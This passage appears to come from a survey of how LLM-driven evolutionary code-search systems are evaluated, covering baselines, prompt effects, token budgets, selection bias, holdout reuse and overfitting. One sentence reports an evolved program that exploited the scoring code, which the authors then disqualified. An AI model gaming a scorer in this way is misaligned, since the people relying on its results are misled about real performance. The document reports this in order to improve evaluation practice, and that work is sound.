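Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for Kaggle competitions, on ten of those in MLE-bench. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor per competition. Sequential sampling did at least as well as AIDE on 6 of the 10, and independent sampling did on 2. A fair coin lands heads at least six times in ten about 38% of the time, so the first result supports only the claim that sequential sampling and AIDE are about equal. Some wins were also tiny, such as 0.9623 against 0.9620 on one competition.

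Baseline programs written in one go almost never ran on these tasks, because the datasets have quirks that the descriptions leave out. Gideoni and colleagues therefore added a step in which the model reads the error messages and repairs its program until it works. Feedback from running the code was necessary on these tasks, but a memory of all past programs and a rule for selecting among them were not.

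The result on ALE-Bench was the most lopsided. Each method wrote 50 programs per problem on a ten-problem subset, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 of the 10. This surprised Gideoni and colleagues, who offer two explanations. ShinkaEvolve sometimes edits only part of a file, which may waste attempts when there are only 50, while the baselines always write a whole program. It also works strictly in sequence, so an early choice can commit the whole run to a poor approach. No experiment has tested either explanation yet. Both would matter less in a longer run, and 50 programs is very few for a method that depends on improving its earlier work.

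### The prompt can do part of the searching

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the 26 circles suggests using circles of different sizes, with larger ones towards the centre, and warns that a purely hexagonal pattern may fail at the edges. It also recommends SLSQP, the numerical optimiser that the final program in Sharma's OpenEvolve run relied on. If a program found with this prompt uses SLSQP, that choice can hardly be credited to the search.

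Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one, keeping everything else, including the starting program, the same. It reached the best known packing in all three runs with the expert prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to measure the effect. If the prompt made no difference, the four successes would still include all three expert-prompt runs one time in five. But the difference is in the expected direction, and it shows how a system with a well-developed prompt could appear to need fewer samples than a system without one.

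Giving every method the same prompt makes a comparison fair only if nobody has tuned that prompt for one of them. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to the baselines, independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling's from 2.6359 to 2.621. The likely reason is that the prompt was written to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve typically made. Independent sampling did benefit from an exact routine for computing the largest possible radii, with which it found the best known packing within 1,000 samples. A minimal prompt comes closest to being neutral, and a careful comparison would also test each method with the best prompt its developers can write with equal effort.

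Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) found in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* that the value of hints varies by problem. Removing the advice and the starting code did not hurt results on the 26-circle problem but hurt them substantially on the Erdős overlap problem. On the sums-and-differences problem, the starting code was misleading because it searched for whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions. A later run with a prompt that described the sparse sets raised the score from about 96% of AlphaEvolve's to 99%, but it also used a different model and a longer time limit.

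### A better formulation beat every search

The uncertainty inequality gives the clearest case of people doing the decisive work. It concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. If f is symmetric and neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, then

A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

for some constant C. Any particular f gives an upper limit on C, so the task is to find an f with a small product.

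Nobody can search through all functions, so someone has to choose a family. Earlier mathematicians, and then AlphaEvolve, used

f(x) = Σ αₙ H₄ₙ(√(2π) x) e^(−πx²), with n running from 0 to 3,

where the H₄ₙ are Hermite polynomials, a standard set of building blocks. Functions of this kind are their own Fourier transforms. A candidate program only has to choose the coefficients αₙ. The best published limit was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered it to 0.3521.

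Gideoni and colleagues then allowed n to go up to 7 and rescaled the polynomials to keep the arithmetic stable. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. The new family gave a further improvement of 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 gained by searching within the old one. A search system that can edit only the program, not the formulation, could not have made this improvement however long it ran.

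The value 0.3482 isn't a record. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) list 0.3216 for AlphaEvolve and 0.3288 for their own system. Scores that far below 0.3521 presumably come from an even wider family of functions, so they can't be compared with the figures in the table above to rank search methods.

Gideoni and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, by shrinking the space on three other problems. With step functions limited to ten steps, for example, all the methods got 0.3824 on the Erdős overlap problem instead of about 0.381. A smaller space can't have a better optimum, so the drop itself proves little. The informative part is that the simple and complex methods ended at the same or nearly the same value each time. (For circles with a radius of at most 0.1, the paper gives the shared result as 2.514. The five-by-five grid with a tiny extra circle obeys that limit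 and scores 2.541, so two digits have probably changed places.)

These problems are small, and any two methods will look alike on an easy problem with little room for improvement. On the kissing number problem, there is no sign that all methods reach the same limit. So the claim that formulation matters more than the search method is well supported for problems where the methods tie, but remains unsettled for the rest.

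### The case for the more elaborate systems

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because the comparison already cost more than $70 for each. The baselines' luck is easier to average out. If c of n independent programs match ShinkaEvolve's score, the chance that a smaller sample of k programs contains at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 5 successes among 2,000 programs, for instance, a sample of 1,000 would contain one about 97% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues used this formula to estimate independent sampling's chances at every budget up to $20. For sequential sampling, they instead calculated what would happen if its recorded rounds ran in random order until the money ran out. But the target in both estimates is still the score of a single ShinkaEvolve run, which could have been a lucky or an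 unlucky one.

Comparing systems on one run each can easily rank them in the wrong order. In *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a team at IBM ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, one system, EvoX, had the worst expected score from one run and the best from 40.

Several newer systems have better-controlled tests. Assumpção and colleagues compared their system, CodeEvolve, with a version that repeats the initial prompt and never shows the model its earlier programs. Each version had three runs with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model with downloadable weights. On a packing of 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score. This is direct evidence that evolution helped, at least with a weaker model on this problem. The researchers also reran ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve with the same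 model and similar budgets, and CodeEvolve found the best answer on 6 of 9 problems.

Yang and colleagues built TurboEvolve, which requests up to seven different programs in one reply so that it pays for the long prompt only once. They ran it five times per task and gave each competing system the same budget. TurboEvolve had the best score in 15 of 16 combinations of task and model. However, the budgets were set to what TurboEvolve needed, from under $1 to about $10, which suits a system designed to be cheap, and the main comparison doesn't include from-scratch sampling. In a more informative test, on the uncertainty inequality, they replaced each joint request with separate requests from the same starting point. At about 800 programs each, the joint version averaged 0.3306 and the separate version 0.3474, where lower is better, so the advantage didn't come only from getting more programs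 for the money.

Evolutionary search also did better than plain prompting in a fair test on a practical problem, dividing a mobile network's capacity among groups of users. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports ten runs per method, with the same model, task prompt and scoring, and 64 proposed programs per run. Plain prompting gained little after its first few attempts, while the evolutionary versions kept improving.

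ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover also retrain the language model during the search. Their published scores are excellent. Assumpção and colleagues list 2.63598 for ThetaEvolve on the 26 circles, and Beck and colleagues list 0.380876 for TTT-Discover on the Erdős overlap problem, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. But both groups copied these figures from other papers, and the runs used different models, so the figures support the claim about the result but not the claim about the method.

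Beck and colleagues tested one form of retraining, which makes random changes to the model's weights and then moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. The average program improved, but the best program was better with the learning rate set to zero, which leaves only the random changes. Training for a high average score rewards safe answers, while a search for records needs a rare exceptional one. This result is a reason to run a controlled test of TTT-Discover, but it can't replace that test because the two training methods differ.

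Their own method, Hill Sampling, falls between the baselines and full evolution. It generates 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, replaces that program if one of the edits scores at least as well, and repeats. With the same number of model replies, it did better than repeatedly editing the original program on circles and on the overlap problem, and about the same on sums and differences. Adding archives, separate populations or measures to increase variety gave no significant gain on the overlap problem, and most of these additions made the results worse.

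Lange and colleagues had found that always editing the current best program gets stuck. Hill Sampling's results probably differ because it tries many more programs. ShinkaEvolve is designed to succeed within about 150 programs, while Hill Sampling's best packing took 14 rounds of 512, or about 7,000. With that many attempts from each starting point, the search is much less likely to get stuck. There is therefore fairly strong evidence for building on good programs, but only weak evidence for most of the other components of these systems.

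### Proof search at hundreds of dollars per problem

Budgets of $20 may be too small to show the benefits of a complex system. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with higher spending. The full agent attempted 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and proved 9, at a few hundred dollars each. In this agent, ten subagents share a population of unfinished proofs, a cheaper model ranks these proofs, and AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover, can fill gaps.

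The researchers then gave the same nine problems to a basic agent, whose subagents each work alone. In each subagent, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof in the Lean language, the Lean compiler reports the errors, and the model tries again. The basic agent solved all nine problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues plot the costs for six. On the two hardest, the full agent was 2 to 5 times cheaper than the basic agent, and on the other four it cost about twice as much.

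Gideoni and colleagues cite this result in a later version of their paper as an example of a simple method that is competitive with AlphaEvolve. That is slightly inaccurate, because the basic agent was compared with a proof agent inspired by AlphaEvolve, not with AlphaEvolve itself. The basic agent also does more than independent sampling, since every subagent revises its own work. The comparison used nine problems that the full agent had already solved, which makes the basic agent's result more impressive, because the comparison could not reveal problems that only the basic agent can solve.

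The choice of language model mattered more than the agent's design. With smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems. Simple agents had done poorly on competition problems when Tsoukalas and colleagues planned the project, and they attribute the improvement since then mainly to better models and the compiler's feedback. They expect the full agent's remaining advantage on hard problems to shrink as models improve. Stronger models than Gemini 3.1 Pro are now available, so that advantage may already be smaller.

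### What an equal budget means

Most papers count proposals, meaning candidate programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) showed that this count hides large differences in token use. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge for them. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, and grows during the run. Across 600 logged runs, one evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On one task, three evolutionary systems differed in tokens per proposal by up to a factor of 1.9.

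So a baseline with the same number of programs gets about a sixth of the computation. Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison, giving both methods the same number of tokens. Evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of task and system, was slightly behind on one, and led by 23 to 28% on the other three. Those three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where building on earlier programs had also helped in the $20 comparison.

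The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that the evolutionary advantage "largely vanishes". The average ratio of evolution's score to sampling's fell only from 1.09 to 1.07 when the comparison counted tokens instead of proposals. The largest change, from 5.06 to 1.02 on one task, came from disqualifying a program that exploited the scoring code.

A small percentage can also be a large difference. On circle packing, two of the three evolutionary systems scored 4% higher than sampling, and doubling the number of samples no longer improved the sampling score. That lead is slightly more than the 3.7% by which the record packing beats a plain five-by-five grid with one tiny extra circle. It would be better to report how much of the gap between a trivial solution and the record each method closes.

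Tokens aren't always the right unit either. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so two runs that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. If each test of a candidate takes hours, the search is limited by the number of tests, and in a 24-hour competition it is limited by time. A sensible rule is to give every method the same amount of whichever resource is scarce and report how much of the others each one used.

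Failures belong in the bill as well. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, follows Tsoukalas and colleagues in averaging cost over successful searches only, and points out that this leaves out what the failures cost. If a search succeeds with probability p, costs s dollars when it succeeds and f dollars when it fails, the expected spending per success is

s + f × (1 − p) / p.

A method that costs $100 per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs $500 per solution on average. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that, for the Erdős problems, the figure of a few hundred dollars per proof excludes the cost of the 344 problems on which the full agent failed.

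Comparing two systems at equal spending is still unfair if one has been tuned more carefully. OpenEvolve's results on the 26-circle problem show how much the setup can matter. Gideoni and colleagues ran it for 300 generations with two OpenAI models and got 2.541, the same score as the plain grid. The best of three runs by Assumpção and colleagues scored 2.6245 with Qwen3-Coder-30B. The best of five runs by Yang and colleagues scored 2.6310 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.6359 with Gemini 3 Flash. A new system could beat OpenEvolve easily or barely, depending on which of these results its developers used as the baseline. The rival should at least be rerun with the new system's model, and its settings should get some tuning too. Gideoni and colleagues tuned ShinkaEvolve, which was not competitive with their baselines at its default settings.

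## Winners picked from noisy scores

Several of the scores in those comparisons were the best of three or five runs. This isn't a problem for a circle packing, which anyone can check exactly. But if a program's score changes from one run to the next, the winning score is partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The resulting excess in the score is called selection bias.

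Overfitting, like selection bias, can produce a program that does worse in the final test than it did in the search. But an overfitted program really is better on the search problems, and it stays better on them when it is measured again. Selection bias appears even when every candidate is equally good. Rerunning the winner, unchanged, on the same problems helps tell the two apart. If its score falls, the difference was selection bias.

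### The best of fifty equal programs

Suppose k candidates all have the same true score θ, and measuring candidate i gives Xᵢ = θ + σZᵢ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The highest measurement belongs to the candidate with the highest Zᵢ, so

E[max Xᵢ] − θ = σκₖ, where κₖ = E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)].

The factor κₖ is 0 for one candidate, 1.03 for 4, 1.77 for 16, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000, so most of the overestimate in the winner's score comes from the first few dozen candidates.

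Now take 50 programs that each answer a question correctly 30% of the time, and measure each one on 90 independent trials. The standard deviation of a measured success rate is

σ = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 90) = 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points. The best of the 50 will on average look 2.25 × 4.8 = 10.8 points better than it is. It scores about 41%, and nothing has improved.

### How much of a winner's lead is real

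Real candidates do differ in quality. Suppose their true scores are spread around the average with a standard deviation s of 2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²) = 5.2 points, and the best of 50 leads the average by about 2.25 × 5.2 = 11.7 points. Only part of the measured spread comes from real differences:

h² = s² / (s² + σ²) = 4 / 27 = 0.15.

The best estimate of the winner's true lead is its measured lead multiplied by this fraction, which gives about 1.7 points, with the other 10 due to luck. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. In 2006 the decision analysts Smith and Winkler gave the name "optimizer's curse" to the disappointment of finding that a winner's true lead is smaller than its measured lead.

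The noise also makes the search pick worse programs. On average, the best of the 50 has a true score 4.5 points above the mean, but the one with the highest measured score has a true score only 1.7 points above the mean. With 900 trials per candidate instead of 90, the second figure would be about 3.6.

This calculation assumes normal errors of equal variance, normally distributed true scores, independent candidates and a single round of selection. Evolutionary search breaks most of these assumptions because its candidates descend from one another and are scored on the same problems, and it selects among them repeatedly.

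*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) adapts the model to candidates that share some of their error and compares its predictions with real runs. In these runs, Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, four rewrites at a time. The loop kept the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small selection set. Among changes accepted in the first round with 16 selection items, the measured gain exceeded the gain on 600 held-out items by an average of 9.1 points, close to the predicted 9.0. The predictions were accurate only on average. In one setting, the excess was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0.

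The loops then used the same items for many more rounds. By the end, the score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above it when the set had 256. The luck in this experiment comes from which items are in the set, so revealing it requires new items rather than another run on the same ones. This luck follows the same arithmetic as random variation between runs, but in practice it is hard to separate from overfitting.

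A lucky score can also raise the threshold for every later candidate, a possible effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. With 16 items, changes that replaced an already selected instruction overstated their gains by 5.2 points, while the model for fresh items predicted 9.7. The smaller overstatement is consistent with a higher threshold, but the experiment could not establish whether that threshold also kept out real improvements.

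### Scaffolds for competition mathematics

The 90 trials in the worked example match an experiment by Lange and colleagues, which ran each candidate three times on 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The candidates were evolved programs called scaffolds, which make a series of calls to a language model.

Gideoni and colleagues compared those scaffolds with ones found by independent random sampling and by ADAS, an earlier system for designing scaffolds. Each scaffold could call GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times per question. ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 scaffolds and random sampling 50, while ADAS made up to 90 evaluations. The final test used questions from the 2025 competition. As a control, they added majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. People designed this method by hand, so its score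 on the 2024 questions had no selection bias.

Every search method lost more than 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 questions. Majority voting, which beat all of the scaffolds in the final test, lost about 5, probably because the 2025 questions are harder. That difficulty doesn't explain the other 5 or more points that each search method lost. Overfitting to the 2024 questions could account for some of them, so repeating the measurement on the same questions is a more direct test for noise. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the winning scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, all the automatically found ones were less accurate than first reported.

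The new measurements also removed random sampling's apparent lead over the other search methods. After ten evaluations, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of the randomly sampled one.

The worked example exaggerates the noise in this experiment. The set of questions is fixed, and questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add no variation between runs. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 points would take more than 60 runs of each question. That implies a standard deviation of at least 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 points, with three runs, compared with 4.8 in the worked example. At 2.2 points, the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points too high, close to the unexplained part of the fall.

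*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports the same problem in evolved pipelines of small code-writing models. Scores fell by 5 to 7% when they were averaged over five runs instead of taken from one. Each generation used only 25 problems, so one lucky answer raised a score by 4 points. The best pipeline after revalidation did not come from the run with the highest score during the search.

### Paying for better measurements

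Measuring every candidate more times would make the scores less noisy, but evaluating one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10. Running each question more than 60 times would cost over 20 times as much as the usual three runs.

Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, which evaluates every candidate briefly and then evaluates only the promising ones again. They estimate that re-evaluating the top 20% uses about half the resources of evaluating every candidate on the larger validation set. For example, running each of 50 scaffolds through the questions three times, then the best ten another ten times, takes 250 passes instead of the 500 needed to run all 50 ten times.

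The choice among the finalists should use only the new measurements, since every finalist's first score is inflated. Picking the highest new score still introduces some bias. In the worked example, a score from 300 new trials has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the best of ten equally good finalists would still score about 4 points too high. The published figure should therefore come from another measurement, made after the choice.

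For that last measurement, Gideoni and colleagues advise using at least 300 effective test questions and a 95% confidence interval. They count ten runs of a 30-question competition as 300 questions. At a 30% success rate, the interval from 300 independent trials extends about 5 percentage points either side. Repeating 30 questions ten times isn't as good as asking 300 different ones, because the repeats reduce the noise between runs but add no information about how the program would do on other questions.

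Oved and colleagues took a similar precaution in their comparison of three evolutionary systems. One task, scheduling database transactions, draws a random workload for every evaluation. They rescored the best program from each run in case an easy workload had inflated its first score.

Measuring each candidate more accurately leaves less of the budget for search. *AdaEva* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed budget across 14 combinations of search system, benchmark and language model. In nearly all of them, scoring every candidate on the full set of problems gave the worst or second-worst results on unseen problems, probably because the search then completed the fewest generations. Small early tests are fine as long as nobody reports their scores as the result. In *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026), for instance, AlphaEvolve searched for programs that shorten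 prompts. Each candidate first had to process two samples without any model calls, then pass a test on a sixth of the data, and only the most promising got a full evaluation.

The easiest precaution is to check, before starting the search, whether it could find gains larger than the noise in the scores. *EvoRank* (2026), which used a language model to evolve ranking systems, advises measuring the noise first, then building one candidate by hand to confirm that the search space offers improvements larger than that. If it doesn't, the search will mostly select candidates that scored well by chance.

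### Probability of improvement and of dominance

Comparing average scores can hide how often one program beats another. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of a scaffold that always scores 20% and another that scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses to the first 90% of the time.

The probability of improvement measures this directly. If A has scores a₁, …, a_N and B has scores b₁, …, b_N, then comparing every pair gives

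P(A > B) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ S(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where S is 1 if A's score is higher, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. A value near ½, such as the 0.49 for ShinkaEvolve, means that neither program tends to win.

A search has to choose among many candidates, so Gideoni and colleagues extended the measure to the "probability of dominance", the chance that one run of a candidate beats one run of each of its rivals. Candidates tied for the top score split the credit evenly. (The printed formula divides by the number of tied rivals, not counting the candidate itself, which would give both candidates in a two-way tie full credit.) Fifty scaffolds with ten scores each can be combined in 10⁵⁰ ways, so in practice one estimates the probability from random draws.

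Using a cascade and this measure helped random sampling find a scaffold that beat all the earlier ones on the test set. However, the scaffold only did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which needs no search.

Neither probability shows how large an improvement is. Someone who will run the program thousands of times and cares about the total should prefer the program with the higher average, even if it usually loses. Luck in the scores also affects both probabilities, so a candidate chosen for its high probability of dominance still needs fresh runs.

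### Choosing the final program on MLE-bench

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much noisy selection lowers AI agents' medal rates in Kaggle competitions. Their agents ranked programs by a validation score, calculated from data available during the search, and submitted the top one. If each agent had instead submitted the program with the best score on the hidden test data, the share of attempts that earned a medal would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points.

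Using the test score throughout the search as well would have raised the medal rate by 9.4 to 16.6 points. Changing only the final choice closed the whole gap for the evolutionary agent and one based on tree search, and more than 60% of it for two agents that always built on the current best program. So the agents were producing better programs than the ones they submitted. Submitting the top three programs by validation score and counting the best result recovered about 10 points.

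These gains are somewhat overstated because test scores are also noisy. Picking the program with the highest test score out of many selects for luck on the test data, just as the agents selected for luck on the validation data. Better selection could recover only part of the 9 to 13 points.

Toledo and colleagues attributed the gap to overfitting. During a 24-hour run of AIDE, the medal rate implied by validation scores kept rising while the actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Many of the same researchers later revised this explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the earlier agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a program could win through a favourable split. Their new system fixes the split before the search, hides the answers from the agents and does all the scoring itself. It uses 10% of the labelled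 data to guide the search and another 10% only to choose the final program.

With this procedure, the agents reached an average percentile of 71.8 on Kaggle's human leaderboards after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When the agents scored themselves, they reached 56.8 and 56.3. Choosing the final program with the search data worked almost as well as choosing it with the unused data, and results kept improving either way. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, the programs chosen with it should have got worse over time.

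This is good evidence against overfitting in runs of up to three days. But the "noise" in this explanation includes bugs in some agents' own scoring code as well as chance. One bug produced perfect validation scores on any split. The new procedure removed the bugs and the lucky splits together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased score for a program if nobody used the set to choose that program. Once people use the score to decide what to try next, later programs also depend on the held-out data, and the scores become less reliable as people repeat this.

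*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with random data. The training and held-out sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random attributes and a randomly chosen label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, took the 500 with the strongest correlations and had them vote on the label. No method can do better than 50% on such data, but accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%. Each attribute's correlation was tiny and accidental, but the analyst had used the held-out set to choose the 500, so their correlations added up when they voted on that set.

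Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. The analyst submits a function that gives each example a score between 0 and 1.
2. The algorithm compares the function's average on the training set with its average on the held-out set.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
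4. Otherwise it returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the analyst asks m questions. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until B of the functions have overfitted the training set, provided that the held-out set has at least on the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

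examples. Because m appears only inside logarithms, the number of questions can be enormous as long as few of them overfit.

But the theorem requires about 70 million held-out examples for 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used far looser settings in their experiment, where 10,000 examples were enough to prevent the false 63%, but the proof does not cover those settings. It also assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one distribution. A small set of hand-picked benchmark problems has too few examples and isn't sampled this way.

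*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) solves the easier problem of keeping a competition's leaderboard accurate. If a submission beats the competitor's previous best score by a fixed margin, the algorithm publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of 0.01, a score between 0 and 1 can improve at most about 100 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the hidden data.

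After k submissions scored on n examples, the error of the best published score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Under Kaggle's system, which published a rounded score for every submission, the error could grow with the square root of k in the worst case, when a competitor sets out to exploit the leaderboard. On submissions from a real Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two systems produced nearly the same rankings.

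The Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far, so a search loop can't rely on it to rank the other candidates. The guarantee also weakens when one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a requirement of roughly M/ε³ examples to keep the error below ε when a participant has M accounts. Running several searches in parallel and comparing their results afterwards creates much the same problem. The guarantee is also useless for small sets of examples. With 90 examples and 50 submissions, the bound on the error is about 0.45, ignoring the constant factor.

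For small sets, using the held-out problems only once is simpler. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a small unused set is better for correcting the average gain across many runs than for measuring the gain from a single run.

### Noise in running times

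Searches for faster code have the same problem. If timings have a standard deviation of 2% and a search tries 1,000 equally fast programs, the one with the best timing will appear about 6.5% faster than it is.

Averaging reduces noise less than the formula predicts, because timing errors are rarely independent. A hot chip or another job on the machine slows everything that runs in the same period, so ten timings in a row can share one error. It is better to alternate the old and new programs on the same machine. Timing the old program against itself in the same way shows how large a "speed-up" noise alone can produce.

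Speed can also affect scores that aren't running times. Programs in ALE-Bench must answer within a time limit, so a program can score better on a faster computer. Gideoni and colleagues ran all their methods on identical machines, adjusted the limits so that the starting program could finish, and took the median of three evaluations of each winner. The scores varied little, so the team didn't need a cascade. Lange and colleagues had used a different kind of machine for the published ShinkaEvolve results, so the new scores can only be used to compare the methods within Gideoni and colleagues' experiment.

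## Overfitting to the problems used in the search

A program overfits when it has a real and repeatable advantage on the search set that shrinks or reverses on other problems.

The usual measure is the generalisation gap, a program's score on the search set minus its score on the held-out set. It can mislead, because one set may simply be harder than the other. Majority voting lost about 5 points between the 2024 and 2025 competition questions although nobody had fitted it to either. It is safer to compare gains over a baseline. If p is the new program and b is the baseline, the gain on a set S is

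Δ(S) = score(p, S) − score(b, S),

and the overfitted part of the gain is Δ(search) − Δ(held-out). A program that beats the baseline by 10 points on the search set and by 4 on the held-out set has lost 6 points and kept 40% of its gain.

The result depends on how far the held-out problems are from the search set. In rising order of strictness, a test can use:

- new instances of the same kind, such as fresh sequences of items from the same random generator;
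- a different distribution, such as the same packing problem with other item sizes, or the same kind of training algorithm on another dataset;
- a different task, such as using a program developed on one puzzle to solve an unrelated one.

A program can pass one of these tests and fail a stricter one, so a claim that it generalises means little unless the researchers say which test they ran.

### New instances of the same kind

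STOP, the 2023 system that improves its own improver, tested its improvers on held-out puzzles from the same generator as the puzzles used for scoring. Over the rounds, GPT-4's improvers did better on the held-out puzzles, but those of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights, did worse.

That fall could have happened without overfitting, because a weak model may just write worse improvers. In that case the search score would fall too, but the graph that Zelikman and colleagues published shows only the held-out score. Their set-up also left little room for overfitting. When the system rewrote its own improver, the prompt contained placeholders instead of the puzzle, so the model could not tailor the improver to a particular puzzle. The search set could affect the result only by determining which improver was kept.

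Contest programs are more exposed to overfitting, because the search uses scores from the public cases of the problem it is trying to solve. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, rescored the programs that four search systems had produced for ten ALE-Bench problems, this time on the private tests. The systems were OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA, which has the language model write down lessons from earlier attempts. Each run lasted 100 iterations. For each run, the researchers compared the private score of the last program to set a new record on the public cases with that of the starting program.

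They scored 30 combinations of system and problem. Both scores improved in nine, the private score fell despite a public gain in another nine, and the private score did not move in the other twelve. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. Their own counts give three:

| System | Problems scored | Private score improved | Private score fell |
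|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In these counts, a loss of 1 point weighs the same as a loss of 1,995. Six of the nine losses were 69 points or less on a scale that runs to about 3,500, and two of those, of 1 and 3 points, could easily be noise. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points.

The two largest losses are about half the whole scale. Losses that large are more likely to come from a program that crashes or runs out of time on some private cases than from gradual fitting to a few public ones, although the published scores aren't enough to confirm this. The gains were just as abrupt, with OpenEvolve gaining 1,606 points on the problem where ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

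The choice of problem seemed to matter more than the choice of system. On one contest, three of the four systems lost private points and only ShinkaEvolve gained, by 30. Each system had only one to three losses, too few to rank the systems, but the results show that a public ALE-Bench score can be a very poor measure of a particular program. Contestants can generate more cases of the same kind, so a search could, with little extra effort, guard against this by scoring its last few candidates on several hundred fresh cases before choosing what to submit.

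### A different distribution

DiscoBench tests more strictly, using separate meta-test datasets. The unmodified human-written code had the highest Elo rating on both groups of datasets, and its rating rose from 1129 on meta-train to 1144 on meta-test. The rating of DeepSeek-V3.2, the best agent, fell from 1031 to 998. These ratings imply that the human code's chance of beating DeepSeek's rose from 64% to 70%.

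Goldie and colleagues call this a sign of overfitting, which is fair if "sign" means suggestive evidence rather than proof. The 95% intervals for the human code's two ratings overlap heavily. On the tasks where agents had to write every module, the human code's rating fell instead, from 1443 to 1388. Elo ratings are also relative, so some must rise when others fall, and an agent, GPT-OSS 120B, had the largest rise between the two sets, at 39 points.

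Two features of the comparison make it harder to interpret. Goldie and colleagues reserved the slowest datasets for the final test to save computing time, so the two groups of datasets differ in running time as well as in whether the agent had seen them. The baseline consists of standard methods that people refined over years on public datasets, which may include some of the test datasets the agent had never seen.

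In the clearest form of overfitting in DiscoBench, agents often hard-coded the shape of the training data, such as the dimensions of an image. Their programs then failed outright on data of another shape, rather than just getting a lower rating. Goldie and colleagues list this with syntax errors among the main causes of failure.

The strongest positive result comes from a study of link prediction, the task of guessing which connections are missing from a network, such as unrecorded friendships or undiscovered protein interactions. Vlaskin and Altmann (2026), in *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks*, built a small system modelled on AlphaEvolve and ran it once with Gemini models, for $52.50, and once with Qwen models, for $9.60. The search set had only ten networks, six of them synthetic. The other four described jazz musicians' collaborations, crimes, London's transport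 system and nouns in the Bible.

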